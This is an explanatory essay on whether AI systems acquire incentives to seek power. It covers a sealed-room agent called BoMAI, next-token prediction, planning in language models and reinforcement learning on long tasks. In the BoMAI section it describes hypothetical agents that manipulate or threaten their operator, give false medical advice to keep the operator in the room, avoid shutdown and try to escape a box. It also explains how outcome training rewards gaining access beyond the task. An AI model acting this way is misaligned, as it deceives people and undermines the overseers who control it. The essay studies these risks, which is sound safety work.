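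Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and each step it spends gathering resources instead raises its later earnings by 0.1 per step. After k steps of gathering, it earns 1 + 0.1k at each of the remaining T−k steps, for a total of (1 + 0.1k)(T−k). This total is highest at k = (T−10)/2. In an episode of 10 steps, the agent should gather nothing. In 20 steps, it should spend 5 gathering and then earn 1.5 per step. In 100 steps, it should spend 45 gathering and then earn 5.5 per step, and in 1,000 steps, it should spend 495 and then earn 50.5. Real investments have diminishing returns, so the best amount of gathering would grow more slowly with the horizon, but it would still grow.

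The result therefore depends on how long the horizon is relative to the time an agent needs to acquire power and benefit from it. A thousand steps is a long time for an agent that needs ten steps to acquire something useful, but a short time for one that needs a million. More capable agents may need less time. In a ten-step episode, an agent that needs 20 steps to acquire power can never benefit from it, but if a more capable agent can acquire the same power in 2 steps, the threshold falls to 1.25. Designers who rely on a short horizon would therefore have to shorten it as their systems improve, or find another way to prevent them from benefiting from power.

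A short horizon also doesn't remove incentives to take actions that increase reward within that horizon. An agent with a horizon of two steps still benefits from grabbing something that raises its reward at the next step. A short-sighted agent may even do more damage of some kinds, because it has no reason to preserve anything it could use up now.

Limiting an agent's resources may not work as well as limiting its horizon. The post about the woodcutter proposes giving a program that improves chess software a budget of 10 million processor cycles, to divide between improving itself and improving the chess software. The program would have to submit its plan for approval before starting. A commenter objected that if there is no upper bound on how good the chess software can be, the goal is still open-ended. More resources would help, so the program would have a reason to look for ways around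 the budget, such as running a successor on another computer. In the commenter's view, the goal itself should need only limited resources. A limited horizon comes closer to this than a budget does, because it limits which rewards count, but it doesn't limit how many resources the agent could use before the episode ends.

### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) deliberately built the cutoff into BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a theoretical agent they describe as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. They contrast it with AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical agent, which considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and maximizes reward. They argue that AIXI would eventually seek power over the world to control its own reward.

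BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes the undiscounted sum of rewards in the current episode and gives no weight to rewards in later episodes. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives 0 for each remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

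The agent cannot affect anything outside the room while the door is closed, and by the time it opens, all the rewards of the episode are fixed. So nothing the agent could bring about in the outside world would raise the rewards it is maximizing. In the investment example, this means k is larger than T however capable the agent is, because the payoff from outside power always comes after the episode ends. A short episode without the room couldn't guarantee this, because a sufficiently capable agent with an internet connection might gain power within minutes.

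But BoMAI acts on a model of the world that it has to learn. Cohen and colleagues point out that the rewards are stored in a computer's memory, which someone could later change. The agent might come to believe that its reward is the number eventually stored there rather than the number the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that leads to tampering with the memory. If nobody has tampered with the memory before, this belief fits the agent's past observations just as well as the correct one does. Ending the episode therefore doesn't ensure that the agent's model leaves out what happens afterward.

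Their solution is to make the agent favour models that use little memory during an episode. Each candidate model has ℓ memory cells for calculating what happens within an episode, and unlimited memory for updating the outside world between episodes. Its starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so a smaller β penalizes memory more severely. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens needs to track only the room. A model in which outside events affect the current reward should need more memory, and so start out less probable.

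The proofs depend on these assumptions:

1. The true description of the environment is among the models that the agent considers, and the true behaviour of its human mentor is among the policies it considers. To satisfy this, the agent has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, which makes the design impossible to run.
2. Any sufficiently accurate model in which the episode's rewards depend on outside events caused by the agent needs more memory than the true model. Cohen and colleagues call this the space requirements assumption.
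3. The room lets no information out while the door is closed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

The mentor is a person other than the operator who sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. The agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of handing over control falls towards 0, and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. By this measure they call the agent intelligent at a human level, although they expect it to do much better.

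The safety theorem concerns the model that the agent considers most probable. A model is benign if its rewards don't depend on events outside the room that the agent caused during the same episode. Cohen and colleagues proved that a severe enough penalty on memory can bring the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models as close to 1 as one likes. An agent that plans with a benign model expects no benefit from power outside the room, though it may still seek power inside it.

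### Objections to the boxed agent

The evidence for the space requirements assumption is thin. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) looks at ten standard reinforcement learning environments, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. For each, it compares the number of variables that describe the environment with the width of the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. The widths range from 8 to 24 units for environments with two to four variables, and reach 400 and 1,600 for two versions of a walking task with 24 variables. Larger environments tended to need larger networks, but the assumption is about a different comparison, between a model of a room and a model of the same room plus the outside world. The widths for the two walking tasks also differ fourfold, even though the tasks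 have the same number of variables. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to settle the matter.

The theorem also applies only in the limit, after some unknown number of episodes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, before then, the agent should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Cohen (2019), *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, is a forum post about an earlier version of the design. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that safety in the limit is easier to get than it sounds. When a wrong model leads to a bad action, its prediction fails and it loses credibility, which can happen only so many times. A proof of this kind implicitly assumes that none of those actions does irreversible damage. Cohen replied that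 he had tried to make his proof work without relying on dangerous behaviour along the way.

Other comments concern the agent's incentives before the door opens. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, pointed out that the agent would manipulate the operator into giving it the highest reward if it could, and Cohen agreed. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they require emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, the agent gets more reward by saying no, because an operator who believes the truth will leave and the remaining rewards will be 0. This is shutdown avoidance within a single episode. A partial remedy from the same discussion is to let the operator give a single reward that ends the episode, so that the agent has no reason to keep the operator in the room.

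Dai also worried about side effects. An operator won over by harmful ideas could spread them after leaving the room, even though the agent had no interest in that outcome. He gave a probability above 0.9 that some such manipulation is the agent's best strategy if the conversations and answers are long enough. Cohen thought a catastrophe unlikely, because the agent would choose its words for their effect on reward inside the room, and nothing would steer the side effects towards disaster. He proposed adding a second person who watches the operator and can end the episode. They disagree about how bad an accidental side effect could be, which the theorem does not address.

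The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator rewards it. Cohen and colleagues consider this more serious than ordinary deception, but not extremely dangerous, because the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving. This defense works if the operator recognizes the threat and keeps a clear head, but less well if the agent has already manipulated the operator.

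Even without manipulation, the agent has a reason to give answers that look good to the operator but may not be correct. Christiano thought that people who relied on the agent would fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers. In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues propose two variants to address this. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other scores the agent on how well its answers help the operator predict real events, and people check those predictions later. The second variant still needs the room, because without it the agent would have a reason to gain power and replace the operator with something better at prediction.

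So the design depends heavily on the room. Cohen said in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that the agent lacks goals in the outside world if and only if the box is secure. One commenter did not trust a door with a kill switch to hold a superintelligent system. Another expected the owners to be the weak point, because they would have a strong incentive to remove the restrictions and run the system continuously in the real world. Cohen thought that owners who understood the danger would keep the restrictions. But keeping them in place would rule out any task that takes longer than an episode or requires the system to act outside the room, which is much of what people want from a capable agent.

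## Why do the theorems fit next-token predictors poorly?

BoMAI needs a locked room to keep its influence on the outside world from affecting its reward. Pretraining achieves a similar separation without a room, because the text that a next-token predictor learns from already exists and the model's outputs during training can't change it.

### The pretraining loss

Pretraining lowers a number, the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens that actually occur. For a document with tokens x1, x2, …, xn and a network with parameters θ (theta), the loss is

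L(θ) = −log p(x2 | x1) − log p(x3 | x1, x2) − … − log p(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

Each p is the probability the network gives to the token before the bar, given the tokens after the bar as input. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the correct token adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61.

Every token in this formula comes from the document. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) states explicitly that the earlier tokens come from the training text, not from the model's own output. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 90% where the document has "cat", its loss goes up at that position, but it still predicts the next token from text that contains "cat".

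Training adjusts θ according to the gradient, which measures how small changes in θ would change the loss. In the formula, θ affects only the probabilities. If the model had written the text itself, changing θ would also change the tokens, and the gradient would need another term for that effect. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts includes this term, but pretraining does not.

For example, suppose that 40% of the documents in a tiny corpus begin with A and 60% with B. After A the next token is always the same, while after B it is equally likely to be any of eight. Even a perfect model then has an average loss of 1.25 on the second token, because log 8 is 2.08 and B occurs 60% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average loss over both tokens is

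−0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1−q) + 1.25

The total expected loss is lowest at q = 0.4, where it is 1.92, and rises to 4.01 at q = 0.99. Raising q, the predicted probability of A, doesn't reduce the expected loss of 1.25 on the second token, because it doesn't make A more common in the documents. A system that wrote the first token itself and was scored only on predicting the second would always write A.

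The pseudonymous researcher janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, used the term consequence-blindness for this property, in which a system chooses its outputs without regard to their effects on the future. janus argued that such a system has no instrumental reason to gather resources or prevent its own shutdown, so consequence-blindness should rule out most kinds of instrumental convergence. The claim is about what training rewards, and janus added that a network may still learn something else.

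The theorems of Turner and colleagues offer very little insight into next-token predictors. If the state is the text so far and the action is the predicted probabilities, the document determines the next state whatever the action is, so every policy has the same visit distribution. If reward depended only on the state, as the theorems assume, every policy would earn the same return and all of them would be optimal. Every state would have the POWER of a state with no choices.

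A predictor in pretraining can't choose any of its states, which is a bigger departure from the theorems than a short horizon. Even an agent with γ = 0 can choose its next state, and that can be enough to make it avoid shutdown. Lengthening the predictor's horizon wouldn't make the theorems fit better, because the best prediction at each position stays the same however much weight later positions get, at least for a network with unlimited capacity.

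In *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, another pseudonymous writer, porby, makes a related argument based on when evaluation happens. A predictor gets a score for every output immediately. An agent learning a game that rewards it only after thousands of moves has to learn moves that have no value in themselves. porby calls the tendency to take such intermediate steps instrumentality. A predictor doesn't need it, because it has nothing left to achieve once it has output its probabilities.

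porby treats instrumentality as a matter of degree. Suppose that a model has to find its way through a building, collect clues and trick the gatekeepers before it can output a prediction, and that it incurs a penalty if it never does. The final task is still prediction against a fixed answer, but training now rewards a long series of steps towards it. The danger therefore comes from how much the model can do before its evaluation, not from whether the task is called prediction.

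### Actions, observations and states

A commenter on porby's essay objected to calling the predictor's score a reward or a utility, because those terms normally apply to states of the world rather than to outputs. porby replied that designers already use rewards that fall between the two. A walking robot might get a reward for reaching a point, or smaller rewards for moving towards it, and designers can keep adding rewards until every output has its own. That is true, but instrumental convergence depends heavily on whether the reward applies to states of the world or to outputs.

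Turner demonstrated this with an agent that watches a black-and-white picture and flips one pixel at each step. If the agent flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", which means the picture freezes and its later actions change nothing. With four pixels, all black at the start, and five steps, three first moves keep the agent alive. It then has four choices at each later step, so there are 3 × 4⁴ = 768 action sequences in which it survives. If it dies, it still has 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences of later actions, but they all produce the same frozen picture.

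Suppose the agent's goal gives a value to each possible outcome. For each definition of an outcome, the table shows how many outcomes there are and how often dying can be the only best first move across all rearrangements of those values.

| What the goal gives values to | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Dying is the only best move in at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories of actions and observations | 256 | 768 | 1 in 4 rearrangements |
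| Histories of observations | 1 | 768 | 1 in 769 |
| The final state | 1 | 8 | 1 in 9 |

The first row shows no convergence because the agent has four possible first moves and dying does as well as any other. Convergence is very strong in the second row. The third row describes an agent that maximizes average reward and stays in its final state forever. Convergence there is moderate because many histories end in the same state. Five flips always leave an odd number of white pixels, and there are only eight such pictures. With 50 steps there would be about 10³⁰ surviving histories, but still only eight final pictures.

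Turner concluded that instrumental convergence comes from goals about observations or states of the world. If a goal instead gives an arbitrary value to every history of actions and observations, the behaviour that best achieves it tends to look like random twitching.

The token loss resembles the first row most closely because it evaluates an action in its context. The score at each position depends on the text so far, the model's output probabilities, and the next token. This mismatch with the theorems would remain even if the text were not fixed and the model's outputs changed what came next, as long as each score still depended on the output itself.

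The comparison is loose. Turner's result concerns arbitrary goals, whereas the token loss is a single, highly structured function, and a predictor that minimizes it doesn't twitch. Some goals over actions do favour seeking power, including the goal of acting exactly as a power-seeker would. Without a general tendency, Turner's argument gives no reason to expect the token loss to favour power-seeking, but it doesn't show that the loss discourages it. His argument also assumes a deterministic environment and a finite number of actions, while text is hard to predict and a predictor outputs a list of probabilities.

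The result in the first row also depends on counting different actions after the agent dies as different histories. If a dead agent could only do nothing, there would be one history after dying instead of 256, and the strong convergence of the second row would return. An agent rewarded for its own actions could then have a reason to stay on, because it can't take those actions when it is off. This reason doesn't arise in pretraining, because no prediction affects whether there will be another one. The fixed text is therefore the more important of the two mismatches.

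### How far ahead do predictors plan?

Although a next-token predictor is scored on each token separately, its computation can still take later tokens into account. To choose between "a" and "an", a model needs information about the word that follows. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) generalizes this point. In a model that assigns probabilities to whole texts, the exact probability of the next token is a sum over every possible continuation. There are too many continuations to add up, so a next-token predictor has to learn to approximate the sum.

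Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for this kind of planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if it had an internal representation of a later word that both caused it to write that word and shaped the words before it. For example, in models that planned, a representation of "accountant" made the model write "an" rather than "a". This ability increased with model size. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

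Anthropic reported the best-known case of planned rhymes in 2025. Its researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it continued a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the model already represented words that rhyme with "grab it" at the line break, and then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". To test whether this was a plan, the researchers changed the representations at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. Changing the same representations at later tokens had no such effect.

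This is strong evidence of planning across a line of verse. But Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further after pretraining, so the experiment can't show which stage produced the ability.

Results for other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that Gemma 2 9B has an internal feature for words that rhyme with "night". The feature tends to be active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where a plan is useful, but not after the second. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at line breaks, and the researchers couldn't steer that model's rhymes by intervening there. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used 1,200 couplets to train and test probes, simple models trained to read information out of a network. The probes could recover the rhyme from the line break, and did so better in larger models. A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it,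 so Anthropic's interventions are better evidence.

How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models that generate strings from a formal grammar compute mostly what they need for the next few tokens, while models that have to find a path also compute a good deal about later steps.

### Does the model prepare for later tokens?

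A network might also do work at one token that helps only with later ones, even if this makes the current prediction worse. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, makes this possible. It calculates a set of numbers at each position, called the hidden state, which later positions can use through attention. A calculation at position 5 can therefore lower the loss at position 20, and training strengthens calculations that do this. janus gives the example of a model that retrieves facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as the name appears, even though the next word is probably just "is".

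Wu, Morris and Levine (*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, 2024) separated two explanations for why a network's computation at one token helps with later ones. With pre-caching, the network computes something irrelevant to the current token because it will help later. With breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the current token happens to help later as well. To distinguish them, they trained myopic models, in which the loss at one position can't change how the network calculates earlier hidden states. A myopic model can still use breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching.

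The first experiment used an artificial task that makes pre-caching useful. The input is a series of random numbers. Usually the model only has to repeat the current number, but with probability p it has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten, take the sine of each result, and output the sum. Calculating each sine when its number arrives is much easier than calculating all ten at once. At p = 0.3, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic model had an error of 1.03. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1.26. At p = 0.01, the errors were 0.096 and 1.10, so ordinary training still taught the model to calculate the sines in advance, even though each one had about a 90% chance of never being needed.

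The difference was small on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

Access to earlier context lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94% of the benefit. In another test, a model used the ordinary model's earlier hidden states but optimized only its current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, which implies that preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02 per token.

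In a second experiment, on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training hurt performance more in larger models. Training started from existing checkpoints rather than from scratch, so the experiment is less direct evidence of how much pre-caching the models would learn in full pretraining. Informal experiments by janus and others on models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters suggested the same trend, though janus had no figures to share.

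But size can't be the whole explanation. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a much larger gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 under ordinary training and 3.29 under myopic training. Its version of myopic training was somewhat stricter, which may explain part of the larger gap, because it also blocked later tokens from adjusting the weights that prepare earlier hidden states for attention.

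Rofin and colleagues also identified a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a calculation useful at one position also runs at others where it isn't. They traced all three influences in a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, and training to predict the next move didn't detectably push the model to represent them. It still learned to represent them, though less reliably, through pre-caching and circuit sharing.

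The same team tested whether the features that mattered most for later predictions in Gemma 2 2B, a larger language model, also helped a probe read off upcoming tokens. For distances of up to five tokens, features with more influence on later predictions helped the probe less. Rofin and colleagues took this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. Their result explains why upcoming tokens can generally be read from a hidden state. It doesn't contradict the rhyme experiments, in which researchers found specific plans at specific places.

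Pre-caching makes a predictor resemble a far-sighted agent in one respect, since the network can trade a higher loss now for a lower loss later. But it can do this only through its own hidden states, and only within the same text. In a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, Caspar Oesterheld gave the example of a model in which one part has to output a Fibonacci number and a weaker part then has to output the next one, which is the sum of the previous two. The first part could help by hiding the previous number in the decimals, writing 55.0000000000034 instead of 55, so that the second part could add 55 and 34 to get 89. Training doesn't teach this trick, because the second part's input is the correct number from the data, not the first part's output. Pre-caching therefore doesn't restore the theorems' conditions, since training still gives no credit for using outputs to change what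 happens next.

### Power-seekers inside a predictor

After training, developers can use a predictor to write text by repeatedly choosing a token from its probabilities and adding it to the text. Its outputs now have consequences. If the text describes an ambitious politician or a scheming machine, an accurate continuation may include plans to gain power, and software that carries out the model's instructions could put those plans into effect.

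janus describes this as power-seeking by the simulated character and not by the simulator. The reason for it is also different. In the theorems, an agent seeks power because power would help with most goals. A predictor outputs a power-seeking step because such steps are likely in texts of that kind. It should therefore seek power about as often, and in about the same ways, as the characters it imitates, and a different prompt could produce a character who resigns from office. A pure predictor would also have no reason to acquire computers in order to improve its own predictions, unless the text called for a character who did that.

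Imitation is another route to similar behaviour, and it may be just as dangerous. In a comment on *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, a reader imagined a model that imitates a committee of ten smart people talking at a thousand times normal speed, so that a year of discussion takes less than nine hours. Given an internet connection and the tools to improve its own AI, the committee might be able to defeat the rest of humanity, and someone could prompt it to try. porby agreed that even a predictor with no instrumentality could cause a disaster in relatively few steps.

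If a next-token predictor imitates a character well enough, the theorems might apply to that character. A character with a lasting goal and real ability to plan for it would have the usual reasons to stay in operation and gather resources. But those reasons would come from the goal the text gives the character, so averaging over every possible reward function would be a poor guide to how often such characters appear.

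The network might also learn a goal of its own and pursue it through its predictions. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* acknowledges that nothing in the training objective rules this out. porby considers it possible but unlikely for ordinary predictors. Such a goal would have to develop through small steps that each improved predictions, while competing with simpler ways of predicting well. The network would also need to hide the goal across an enormous number of scored tokens. This argument is weaker for unusual inputs, because scores on the training text don't directly constrain what the model does elsewhere. porby had no experiments to settle the matter and asked others to run some.

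### Predictions that change the text

Consequence-blindness also depends on the training text being independent of the model. This is becoming less true as people publish text that language models wrote or influenced, and later models train on it. Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores a related worry, that a machine built only to predict might come to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

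For example, suppose a forecaster publishes a probability q that a bank will suffer a run, and customers react to the forecast so that the actual probability is 0.1 + 0.8q. A forecast of 10% leads to an actual probability of 18%. If the forecaster retrains on the outcomes and publishes 18%, the actual probability rises to 24%. With repeated retraining, both approach 50%, where the forecast is correct and retraining no longer changes it. But its average log loss there is 0.69, the same as for predicting a fair coin toss.

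The forecaster could lower its loss by influencing the outcome. If it published a 4% chance of a run, the actual chance would be about 13% and the average loss about 0.46. The forecast would be wrong, but the outcome would be more predictable. Publishing 96% would give exactly the same loss and an 87% chance of a run, so minimizing loss alone would not favor calming the customers over ruining the bank.

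Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied such cases in 2020 under the name performative prediction. They distinguish stable predictions, which fit the data they produce better than any other prediction would, from optimal ones, which have the lowest loss when each prediction is scored on the data it produces. In the bank example, 50% is stable, while 4% and 96% are optimal. Ordinary retraining moves towards 50%, despite its higher loss, because each round treats the latest outcomes as fixed.

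Retraining can still produce self-fulfilling predictions by accident. If customers panic whenever the forecast is at least 50%, making the actual probability 98%, and otherwise stay calm, making it 2%, then both 98% and 2% are stable forecasts. A forecaster that starts at 60% will end up at 98%, and one that starts at 40% will end up at 2%, though neither has looked for the forecast that would make the outcome easier to predict.

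When predictions influence later training text, a model's outputs affect future states, which meets one of the theorems' missing conditions. Training still gives the model no credit for those effects if each round treats the text as given. Selection between models could supply that credit. If a company released several models, measured how well each one predicted the text that appeared afterwards, and kept the best, it would be selecting for models that make the world easier to predict. With enough rounds, this would favour models that influence the world to improve their later scores, and such models are much closer to the agents in the theorems.

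David Krueger and colleagues designed a test for this kind of incentive. A system repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self, which lowers its reward now and raises it at the next step. A consequence-blind system should never cooperate. Yet a form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, can fail the test even with γ = 0, and so can a supervised predictor if an outer training loop adjusts how it learns. A short-sighted objective therefore doesn't guarantee consequence-blindness when the system learns from data it has influenced.

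The test is harder to apply to a pretrained language model. Someone has to explain the game in a prompt, and if the model cooperates, it may simply be imitating a far-sighted player. Krueger suggested training the model on the game with rewards for one step at a time. If it still learned to cooperate, he would regard that as fairly strong evidence of a dangerous system.

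## What changes when a language model is trained on the outcomes of long tasks?

When a model acts in an environment and is trained on the result, its outputs change what comes next. Suppose a model must fix a program that keeps crashing on a company's server. It can ask for access to the server's log, read the log and submit a fix. An automatic test then gives a reward of 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. Asking for access doesn't fix the program, so training can reinforce that step only because of what it makes possible later.

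### The policy gradient

Write π(a | s) for the probability that the model takes action a in state s, and J(θ) for the expected return of a model with parameters θ. For an episode of T actions without discounting, the gradient of J is

∇J(θ) = E[G1 ∇log π(a1 | s1) + G2 ∇log π(a2 | s2) + … + GT ∇log π(aT | sT)]

This is the policy gradient, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, E is the average over episodes that the model produces, and Gt is the sum of the rewards from action t to the end of the episode. Training moves θ in this direction, which strengthens each action in proportion to the reward that follows it.

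Pretraining lowers its loss by moving θ in the direction

∇log p(x2 | x1) + ∇log p(x3 | x1, x2) + … + ∇log p(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

The gradient for imitation has the same kind of terms as the policy gradient, but its tokens come from a document instead of the model, and each has a weight of 1. If a human expert had written all the attempts and all of them had succeeded, every weight in the policy gradient would be 1 and the two gradients would be the same.

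Suppose the model asks for access to the log 10% of the time, and its fix works 80% of the time with the log and 20% without it. When it asks, reads the log and submits a fix that works, G1, G2 and G3 are all 1, although the reward arrived only after the third action. Let z be a parameter that sets the probability p of asking, with p = 1/(1+e^(−z)). A small increase in z raises log p at a rate of 1−p, or 0.9, and lowers log(1−p) at a rate of p, or 0.1. Failed attempts have a weight of 0, so two cases contribute to the gradient for z:

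- The model asks and succeeds: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072
- The model doesn't ask and succeeds anyway: 0.9 × 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.018

The total is 0.054, so training increases z. With a step size of 1, about 45 updates raise the probability of asking from 10% to 90%. If training credited each action only with its immediate reward (γ = 0), asking would have a weight of 0 and the model would learn nothing about it.

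The theorems of Turner and colleagues fit this kind of training much better than they fit pretraining. Different policies lead to different states, and the reward depends on the outcome, such as whether a program runs, regardless of the words the model used. Developers also train on thousands of different tasks, so an action that helps with most of them, such as getting access or saving a backup, becomes more likely overall. This resembles instrumental convergence, but which actions help with most tasks depends on the tasks developers choose, and they can include tasks that penalize unnecessary access.

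The model might learn a habit from this, such as asking for logs whenever a program crashes, or it might learn more generally that access is useful. Both lead to the same actions in training and earn the same reward, so the policy gradient doesn't determine which one the model learns.

### One score for the whole episode

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, has the model attempt the same task several times. It then weights every token in an attempt by the attempt's score minus the group's average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the repair. It asks for access in four and succeeds in three of those. Of the four attempts without access, one succeeds. The average score is 0.5, so each success has a weight of 0.5 and each failure −0.5. Asking for access gets a total weight of 1 and not asking gets −1. Any mistakes and detours in the successful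 attempts also get 0.5 each, and the model needs many more attempts before these average out.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the undiscounted return is the probability of success. This amounts to γ = 1 until the episode ends and γ = 0 afterwards. Outcome training is therefore still myopic, but it ignores what happens after the episode instead of what happens after the next token. A shutdown in the middle of the task loses the model its whole reward, but a shutdown after it has submitted its answer doesn't affect the reward, and neither do resources saved for the next task.

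As described earlier, an episode of T steps resembles a discount rate of γ = 1 − 1/T, so a task with 50 commands corresponds to γ = 0.98 and one with 1,000 commands to γ = 0.999.

Ayoub and colleagues also tried discounting within the episode. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens the model spent on reasoning. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful attempts take L steps on average, its return is approximately

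p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

They proved that, for any finite set of policies, a γ close enough to 1 favours the policies most likely to succeed and, among those, the ones that use the fewest tokens. If γ is too low, a less accurate policy can score higher because it is shorter. For example, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time in 1,000 tokens scores higher than one that succeeds 88% of the time in 200 tokens only if 1−γ is below about 0.00003.

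Their experiments mostly supported this. On a set of school mathematics problems, discounting cut the average answer of the model Qwen2.5 7B from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Discounting also shortened the answers of another model, Phi-4, to olympiad problems by a third and lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point.

These discounts barely shorten the horizon. In a series of runs with a smaller model, 1−γ was at most 0.0000005, which gives a horizon of at least two million tokens, although no answer could be longer than 1,536. Such a small discount can still affect training, probably because GRPO usually divides the scores in a group by their spread. If every attempt in the group is correct, the scores differ only because of length. But for an agent that maximizes this discounted return, a detour of 10,000 tokens reduces the reward by at most 0.5%, which gaining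 access to something useful would easily make up for.

### How long are the episodes?

AI laboratories seldom publish the length of their training episodes. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, collects the public figures. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for early reasoning models. He guessed that training on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half would need more than a million tokens per episode. At 100 tokens a second, a model takes nearly three hours to write a million tokens.

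Research published in 2026 gives task lengths in other units. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) compares agents trained with fixed limits of 15 and 50 turns, where a turn is one exchange with the environment. It finds that longer limits stop improving the reward after a certain point. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) raised the time limit in stages to train an agent for much longer tasks, such as those in PaperBench, a test built around research papers.

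The best indication of how long training episodes last at the leading laboratories is a remark by Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he estimated that reinforcement learning would run over "a week or a month at most" and ruled out year-long episodes. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that long-running models may act on their own for days or even weeks, but this describes how the models run, which may differ from how the company trained them.

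Long episodes are hard to learn from even if every decision in them is easy. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 10 steps without a mistake in 90% of attempts, 100 steps in 37%, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks that require the same reasoning and differ only in the number of steps, and found that length alone made training severely unstable. Letting the model bundle several steps into one action helped on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation, as did splitting the goal into subgoals. Models trained this way also did better on tasks longer than the ones they had trained on.

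Other researchers have found further obstacles:

- A single average score is a poor reference point for judging actions late in a long episode. In a search experiment, *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) shows this mismatch growing with the number of turns, until subtracting the average can make learning noisier than subtracting nothing.
- A model can hold only so much text at once. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes search agents that run out of room before giving an answer, so training gets no final reward to learn from.

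Partly for these reasons, developers are moving towards scoring individual steps, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents. *h1*, however, keeps a single reward for the outcome and joins simple problems into gradually longer chains. Scoring steps shortens an agent's horizon only if the scores leave out what each step led to. If a step's score is an estimate of how likely the task is to succeed from there, asking for access to the log still gets credit for the repair.

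### How much of training is reinforcement learning?

The share of training computing power used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly, though Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that public data on it are thin. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all the gains came from later training. The clearest case is Cursor's coding model Composer 1.5. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor disclosed using more computing power for reinforcement learning than went into pretraining the underlying model.

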